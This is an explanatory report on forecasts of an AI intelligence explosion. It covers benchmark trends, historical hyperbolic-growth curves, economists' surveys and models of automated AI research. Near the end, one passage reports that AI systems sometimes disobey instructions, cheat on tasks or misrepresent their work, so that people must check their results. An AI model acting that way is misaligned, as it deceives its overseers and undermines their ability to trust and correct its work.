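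On this scale, the best models have improved almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as they did in the two years before. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the measures it examined, but those measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test in which models solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it might have missed a change. Even so, the faster progress may not extend to work that is hard to check.

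"Almost twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the index stands for the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether one more point on a benchmark is always the same increase in ability. The index can show that one model is better than another, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is improving exponentially or that it is slowing down.

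The index also has no score that naturally marks human-level AI. To get a date from it, forecasters have to convert its points into another measure, usually time horizons, and then make all the assumptions that forecasts from time horizons require.

### What the tests leave out

Tests that a computer can mark are biased toward clear-cut tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they leave out the messiness of real work, even in computer science. In research, success is often ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, it may take a long time to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

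METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small samples of unusual work, but choosing what to test and judging arguments are large parts of a researcher's job, and a benchmark made of problems with known answers does not include them.

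Naam tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI handles tasks inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the time horizons that Naam estimates from models' index scores are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. By these ratios, the internal horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. For the best models in September 2026, Naam's estimate from index scores is 26.7 hours.

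Part of this gap probably comes from converting index scores into hours. METR's longest measured horizon, two months later, was 27 hours at 50 percent success. If the ratio between GPT-5's horizons at 50 and 80 percent still applies, that would be about five hours at 80 percent, still roughly 25 times OpenAI's figure. The tasks also differ, since METR's come with clear instructions and a known solution, while employees give AI vague requests, including some that may be impossible. Naam discusses this objection, and the difference does make the internal figures look worse. But vague requests are part of real work, so a forecast of human-level AI has to allow for them.

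OpenAI's own description sounds far more favorable. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both accounts can be accurate, because a system may sometimes complete a clearly specified task that would take a person several days and still need supervision on ordinary requests that would take a person 15 minutes.

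### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test had 136 groups of four closely related questions, and 18 models answered each question six times. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly, four times each, averaged 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 percent on a single try and 63 percent on the stricter measure. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right on only some tries.

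Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models miscounted objects, misjudged their positions and made mistakes when objects partly hid one another. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 98 to 55 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 70 to 67 percent on vision questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses, so the problem is not limited to one exam.

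These results do not show that people are more reliable than AI overall. Individual people got 91 percent of the sample questions right, below the best models' score on a single try, and Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer sixteen times. The researchers also kept only groups of questions in which at least three of four people had solved the original, and only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so neither score would be typical of everyday questions.

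Among the candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while models did the reverse. If human-level AI must match people at *every* task, the date it arrives depends on its weakest ability. A time horizon for software or an average over benchmarks mostly reflects its stronger abilities.

### Are the gaps closing?

On the weaknesses that Kelly and colleagues measured, newer models are improving quickly.

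| Share of question groups answered correctly every time | All questions | Vision only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83% | 74% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74% | 62% |

Each company's newer model failed about half as often as its earlier one. All four models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions in late July 2026, so both improvements took less than four months. If that pace continues, failures at counting mugs will not delay human-level AI for long.

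There is less evidence on judgment. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. But a test in which no AI-designed evaluation was useful gives only a starting point of zero, not a rate of improvement. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trends predicted. Companies can train a model to count objects because they know the right count, but they have no comparable answer key for whether a research question was worth asking. Forecasters who expect judgment to improve as fast as vision are relying on an analogy, and their dates depend on that assumption more than on any other.

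### Ability and acceleration

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure how able AI systems are, but an intelligence explosion depends on how that ability affects the speed of further progress. A model could reach a one-year time horizon through decades of steady human engineering or through a few months of machines redesigning themselves, and its score would be the same either way.

METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four, but this could have happened without AI doing any AI research. Companies were buying more computing power and training their models on the kind of task that METR can check, and either could make scores rise faster.

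The time horizon could even suggest a singularity where there is none. A model no better than a dependable employee might complete 90 percent of its tasks, however long they would take a person. Its success rate would never fall to 50 percent, so its horizon would be infinite and the line on METR's chart would rise without limit.

A more direct approach is to measure the speed of AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside one company. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. This persuaded Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)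 to forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI research would be largely automated in 2027.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate relies partly on gains on Epoch AI's index, so Lewis's objection applies again. Gaining twice as many index points in a year may be more or less than twice as much progress.

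Other ways of measuring the speed have their own problems. METR ran trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Early 2025 models slowed experienced developers down, while later ones seemed to speed them up. By early 2026 some developers were refusing to take part or holding back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understated the benefit. OpenAI's follow-up report, *The jagged frontier* (2026), counts the code and experiments its researchers produce and tracks the company's own version of the capabilities index. OpenAI had cautioned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

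Even a perfect measurement of how much AI speeds up research would have to be repeated to show whether the speed keeps rising as models improve. An intelligence explosion would require it to keep rising, even without matching increases in staff and computing power. If AI doubles the speed of research once and the resulting better models only maintain that doubling, progress is faster but does not keep accelerating.

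## Singularity dates based on long-run growth

Records of population and economic output go back much further than tests of AI, and they show growth speeding up over thousands of years. Several researchers have fitted curves to these records and extended them into the future. Some of the curves reach infinity on a particular date, which can be read as the date of a singularity without any forecast of human-level AI.

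### Growth that reaches infinity

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same. At 2 percent a year it doubles about every 35 years, however large it becomes, and it is finite at every date. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. One equation covers both cases, for a quantity *y* at time *t*:

d*y*/d*t* = *a* × *y*^(1+*b*)

Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, *a* × *y*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the rate is always *a* and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, the rate rises as *y* rises. To solve the equation, collect the *y* terms on one side and integrate from a starting value *y*₀ at time zero:

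*y*^(−*b*) = *y*₀^(−*b*) − *a* × *b* × *t*

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero when *t* = 1 ÷ (*a* × *b* × *y*₀^*b*). The left-hand side is 1 divided by *y*^*b*, which can be zero only if *y* is infinite. Since *a* × *y*₀^*b* is the growth rate at the start, the wait has a simple form:

years until infinity = 1 ÷ (*b* × current growth rate)

With *b* = 1 and a growth rate of 2 percent, the singularity is 50 years away. The table compares this case with exponential growth from the same starting point.

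| Years from now | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 10% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

In this example, each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No real population or economy can double infinitely many times, so the equation must stop working by the date at which the curve reaches infinity, and it may stop long before then.

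### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot announced in the journal *Science* that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

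population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth with *b* close to 1. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that animals in a crowded space compete, while people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might survive better and grow faster. They calculated that Napoleon could have used the population figures available in his time to predict doomsday to within 30 years.

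The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the published margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, Time's report on the original paper, already noted that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and the paper proposed that society control it by limiting births.

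For more than thirty years, the formula did well. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

By then the pattern behind the curve had not held for decades. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). The formula required only about 1.7 percent in 1968, so the real population was then pulling ahead of the curve, and this lead hid the slowdown for years. The required rate rose to 3 percent by 1994 and 14 percent by the start of 2020. The formula's predictions stayed close to the real figures only until the 1990s, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*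 (Shendruk, 2026). For the start of 2026 the formula gives about 205 billion people. The actual number that October was about 8.3 billion, according to *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (TechSpot, 2026).

Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. The average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s. One explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

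A singularity date fitted to past data can therefore fail even after the curve has matched two thousand years of history and then three decades of new data. The margin of five and a half years measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the curve was right, but did not include the chance that growth would leave the curve. The forecast's failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the size of the population, and before November 2026.

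Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses newer data, up to 2023, and finds that population growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating that hyperbolic growth gives a singularity in 2030. This date is no more believable than 2026, because the growth rate has been falling for over fifty years.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as a series of exponential periods instead of one accelerating curve. He used a data series by the economist Brad De Long, which he changed to match newer estimates of prehistoric population.

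Three "modes", hunting, farming and industry, fit this series well. Each multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. In an earlier online message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he had expected the change within about fifty years and a doubling time of one month to four years. He put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years, and a hundredth of that is about eight weeks.

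Growth in Hanson's model would settle at a new exponential rate after the change, so his curve never reaches infinity. An economy that doubled every eight weeks would still fit Kurzweil's idea of a singularity, in which change becomes extremely rapid. But Hanson's three growth modes give only two past transitions from which to predict a third, and his estimates of the next doubling time ranged from days to years.

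### Roodman's 2047

David Roodman, then a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, added chance to the earlier idea of a single accelerating process. His paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, growth has a part that rises with the size of the economy, a constant part that mainly represents decay, and random shocks such as plagues and wars. Running the model thousands of times produces alternative histories, and in some of them the economy takes off thousands of years before it did in reality.

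The best fit gives *b* = 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Starting from the world economy of 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations. The 95 percent confidence interval for that median date is plus or minus 16 years. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, a figure that means little unless the model is right. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable.

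Other data give other dates.

| Data used | Median year of explosion |
| --- | --- |
| World output from 10,000 BC to 2019 (Roodman's preferred series) | 2047 |
| World output from 1 million BC | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

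In the fourth row, adding nineteen years of data moved the date sixteen years later, so the singularity remained almost as far away as before. The date from De Long's series has already passed.

Roodman warns against taking the infinity literally. Real inventions take time to spread, which would make output extremely large but not infinite. His model also assumes that people don't adjust how they invest as circumstances change, and it leaves out limits on energy and natural resources. When he modified a related model to include resources that economic activity depletes, the explosion turned into a collapse. He therefore reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up, crash or do both. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, if one comes.

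### Ancient guesses and recent slowness

The early figures are partly assumptions. Roodman's value for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of the income needed to survive. The climate researchers whose error ranges he uses put the uncertainty in population at 100 percent for that date and 75 percent for AD 1. Two historians whose figures he relies on jokingly admitted that they sometimes guessed. Published estimates often agree, but partly because scholars have copied and adjusted earlier ones.

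These errors may affect the date less than one would expect. Cutting the oldest figures to about a third, with smaller cuts to later ones, moved the predicted explosion only from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. However, this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it cannot show whether growth sped up smoothly, as in Roodman's model, or was steady for long periods and then jumped, as in Hanson's. There are so few reliable figures from before 1500 that it is hard to tell which pattern is right, and only smooth acceleration gives a date when output becomes infinite.

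The recent figures are far more reliable, and they count against 2047. By the formula for the waiting time, an economy with *b* = 0.55 that is 28 years from infinity should be growing at 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7 percent a year. Putting that rate into the formula instead moves the date to about 2069. (Both calculations leave out the model's decay and random shocks.)

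Roodman found the same problem when he compared each figure with the model's prediction from earlier ones. Growth was unusually fast from 1820 to 1913 and has been slower than expected since about 1960. Random shocks should not push growth in one direction for a century and then in the other for sixty years. The way the economy grows seems to have changed, though Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation.

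Growth may even be slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, rises by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. This pattern holds across countries and periods, and corresponds to *b* = −1 in the equation at the start of this section. Productivity that rises from 100 to 101 in a year grows by 1 percent, but the same step from 200 is only half a percent. Although this result concerns productivity, and Roodman's curve covers total output over a much longer time, it is strong evidence against assuming that modern economies accelerate by default.

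### What AI would have to change

The usual explanation is that a feedback loop accelerated growth until the loop broke. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that labor, capital and technology could all build up over the past 10,000 years. The loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer increased the number of workers. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years.

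New ideas also become harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that the population must then grow just to keep economic growth steady. If higher output again increased the population, economic growth could accelerate.

Roodman gives an example of how the loop works. An economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one and reaches 6. Output becomes 6 × 6, or 36, so it has grown fourfold and then ninefold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

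In models of explosive growth, AI replaces human labor, so output can again increase the effective workforce. A company could turn its profits into more workers by buying computers and robots, without waiting for people to be born and educated. Some of those new workers would develop better technology. AI that only makes existing workers more productive does not create this feedback loop. If people remain essential for some tasks, those tasks can limit growth across the whole economy. Feedback within AI research is a separate, narrower process.

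The historical curves contain none of these assumptions about AI. Roodman used no measurements of computing power or AI ability, so his date would still be 2047 if all AI research had stopped in 2019. AI researchers in the 2023 survey also gave 2047, as the year by which high-level machine intelligence has an even chance of existing. The two methods are unrelated, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't make either date more likely to be right.

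### Signs in today's economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics. In his model, cheaper computing makes growth take off only if computing can easily replace other inputs. In that case, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus found that productivity growth had slowed instead, and that the two shares had risen, but only slowly. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

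Newer data still don't meet the productivity test. US total factor productivity grew by only about 1 percent a year over the five years to 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. This shows that an economic singularity had not begun by 2025, but it is weaker evidence about what much more capable AI would do.

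Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, and 38 superforecasters. One scenario assumed rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while working as cheaply and reliably as people do. This is close to human-level AI, but it is an easier standard because it covers most tasks rather than every task.

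| Median forecast of yearly growth in US output | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists, all possibilities considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expected slower growth than during the postwar boom, when the American economy grew by an average of about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. Their most common explanation was that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to spread. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. On average, they gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

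The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' probabilities for the late 2040s under rapid progress and found a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent a year. Growth at that rate would double the economy in less than nine years, but it is still far below the 30 percent that Davidson calls explosive. Some specialists expect much faster growth. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labor.

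The survey also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Even if they agreed on a date for human-level AI, most of this disagreement would therefore remain.

The economists' job forecasts help explain why they expected so little acceleration. Their median forecast under rapid AI progress was that 55 percent of American adults would still be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent in early 2026. The models of explosive growth assume that machines can replace nearly all of those workers.

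## Whether automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion

AI that helps build better AI could start a feedback loop long before machines replace most workers. The chance that capable machines would trigger an intelligence explosion, and how long that would take, depend largely on whether this loop accelerates.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's idea as a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote "AI" for machines at human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. In outline, the argument runs:

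1. There will be AI before long, unless a defeater prevents it.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

A defeater might be a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers gave no date in his argument, and he allowed "before long" to mean within centuries.

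To support the third premise, which describes the explosion itself, Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 25 rounds, the machines are almost eleven times as intelligent as the first one, and the growth has no limit. But if each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), the machines never become more than about 2.7 times as intelligent as the first one. The two processes look much the same for the first few rounds.

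Chalmers pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they could design. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), objects that such an example shows large gains from extra ability at one point on the scale, while an intelligence explosion requires the gains to stay large over many rounds of improvement. He thinks a claim of sustained acceleration requires strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the opposite.

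One objection to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) found that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips rose more than eighteenfold from the early 1970s to the 2010s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of research instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would speed up tenfold and no further. He adds that physics limits computing, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

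The chess example is the weakest of these. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. When a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This doesn't save Chalmers's argument, though, because it also means that nobody knows which scale "10 percent more intelligent" should refer to.

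The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is a more serious obstacle, but chips kept improving exponentially because the number of researchers grew too. In an intelligence explosion, the researchers would be AI systems, and each improvement in AI would enlarge this workforce. The outcome therefore depends on whether the workforce would grow faster than ideas become harder to find.

### A model of the feedback loop

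Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied economists' standard model of research to this question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered software only, because companies can put better software to work almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. In the model, *A* is the level of AI software and *R* is research effort:

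growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves.

As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

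growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth accelerates if the ratio *r* = *λ* ÷ *β* is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After full automation, each doubling of software also doubles research effort, which then produces *r* more doublings of software.

Suppose *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. The curves fitted to world population also reach infinity in a finite time. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. The tenth doubling takes six and a half years, and progress slows even though machines do all the research.

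### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on *r*. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Eth and Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9.

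The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with progress that fades.

Averaging the central estimates gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, or an *r* of about 1.39. Chan and colleagues start from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before, and the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

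The table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*, keeping the same first doubling and setting *β* to 1.

| *r* | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software needed by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 5 years | 10 billion times |
| 1.2 | 2.6 years | 100,000 times |
| 1.39 | 1.4 years | about 370 times |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13 times |
| 1 or less | never | |

An *r* only slightly above 1 is therefore not enough for an explosion in practice. With an *r* of 1.1, software would have to become ten billion times better before progress was ten times faster, and it might reach a physical limit first. Chan and colleagues accept that such limits must eventually push *r* below 1, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

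The average *λ* of 1.40 is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, although economists who use this model usually assume that crowding keeps *λ* at 1 or below. Lowering *λ* to 1 while keeping *r* at 1.39 would delay the tenfold speed-up only from about 17 months to 23, but the implausible *λ* may be a sign that something else was driving progress.

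Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so Chan and colleagues suspect that the estimates count gains from bigger computers as the work of researchers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but much less in small ones. If they are right, the true *r* with a fixed stock of computers would be lower than the estimates.

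Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most studies of *r* leave out improvements made after an AI model's initial training. Treating a smarter AI as a larger number of average researchers may also understate its value, since many average researchers may not replace one genius. Counting published authors could bias *r* in either direction. The largest unknown is whether a model that economists have checked only against growth of a few percent a year still applies when growth is many times faster.

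### Would computing power hold it back?

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait their turn to run an experiment.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on spending at leading AI companies to try to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of their analysis, the two were highly interchangeable, so more researchers could keep progress going. In the other, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and found that extra researchers could hardly make up for missing computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, a software-driven explosion would be impossible in that case. More efficient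 software would not remove the bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the large training runs by the same proportion.

Nobody has the data to choose between the two versions. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, which favors the first version. But a small experiment may not show whether an idea works at the largest scale.

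The same dispute affects estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic has stated that the speed-up would have to be roughly ten times what it observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean about 40 times. The table converts these figures by assuming that each doubling of researchers' speed raises the overall pace by the same percentage.

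| Source of estimate | Speed-up of researchers that doubles progress | Effect of doubling researchers' speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | Progress 35% faster |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | Progress 26% faster |
| Anthropic | about 40 times | Progress 14% faster |

If AI made every researcher a hundred times faster, overall progress would be more than seven times faster on the first estimate but only about 2.4 times faster on the last. Evidence that AI makes researchers more productive is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much progress depends on computing power.

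### Would waiting hold it back?

Some steps in AI research take time no matter how many researchers there are, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress eventually speeds up so much that a year's worth takes five weeks, less than half the length of one such run. Companies could repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it, or use better methods to shorten training, but it is unknown how much either would help.

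Ord shows that this delay also matters mathematically. A new system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute, and Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. The standard model instead treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately sped up the next.

Suppose AI begins at level 1 and each three-month cycle raises its level by the square of the current level. The levels are 1, 2, 6, 42 and, after a year, 1,806. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite at every date. If the level instead grew continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity after three months, when the step-by-step process has reached level 2.

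Ord proves that a feedback loop made of separate cycles can reach infinity at a finite date only if the cycles become shorter without limit, and do so quickly enough. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this condition. In it, AI does the work of doubling computer speed, and faster computers make the AI faster. If the first doubling took two years, the next one year and the next six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But the time needed to train a model or build a chip factory is unlikely to shrink to nothing. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI takes over more of the work, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the cycles cannot get much shorter, and finally level off.

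This makes a literal mathematical singularity less likely, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Ord also finds that measurements over a limited period cannot prove whether an explosion is under way. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would never reach infinity if the pattern continued, even though it looks explosive. Weak returns now could also be followed by stronger ones. An *r* above 1 today is therefore some evidence for an explosion, but the value applies only to the range in which researchers measured it. Ord recommends requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much the cycles are shortening.

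The model also leaves out part of what Good had in mind. When *A* stands for efficiency, growth in *A* means a larger number of AI researchers, not more intelligent ones. Ord calls this a labor explosion. Even an unlimited number of today's systems might do poorly at work for which nobody can write an automatic test.

### How good is AI at AI research?

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. Tests of how close AI is to doing so have given mixed results.

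Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. Other AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts. An automated system also generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

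But people still have to step in when AI disobeys instructions, cheats on a task or misrepresents its work, and it cannot complete some tasks at all. For example, GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If people have to check every result, research cannot go faster than they can check it, however many AI researchers a company runs. Thorstad expects this kind of bottleneck.

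Anthropic's internal records show that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. That is a very fast change, but the remaining 74 percent probably includes the hardest work.

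If AI could do all AI research, the workforce would be far larger than today's. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way gives 2 to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers now at the leading companies. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use none of its computers to serve customers.

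### How much has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

The most direct measurement of the loop so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated the pace of progress at about twice its earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers interviewed staff and analyzed about eleven weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and that the estimate refers to well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

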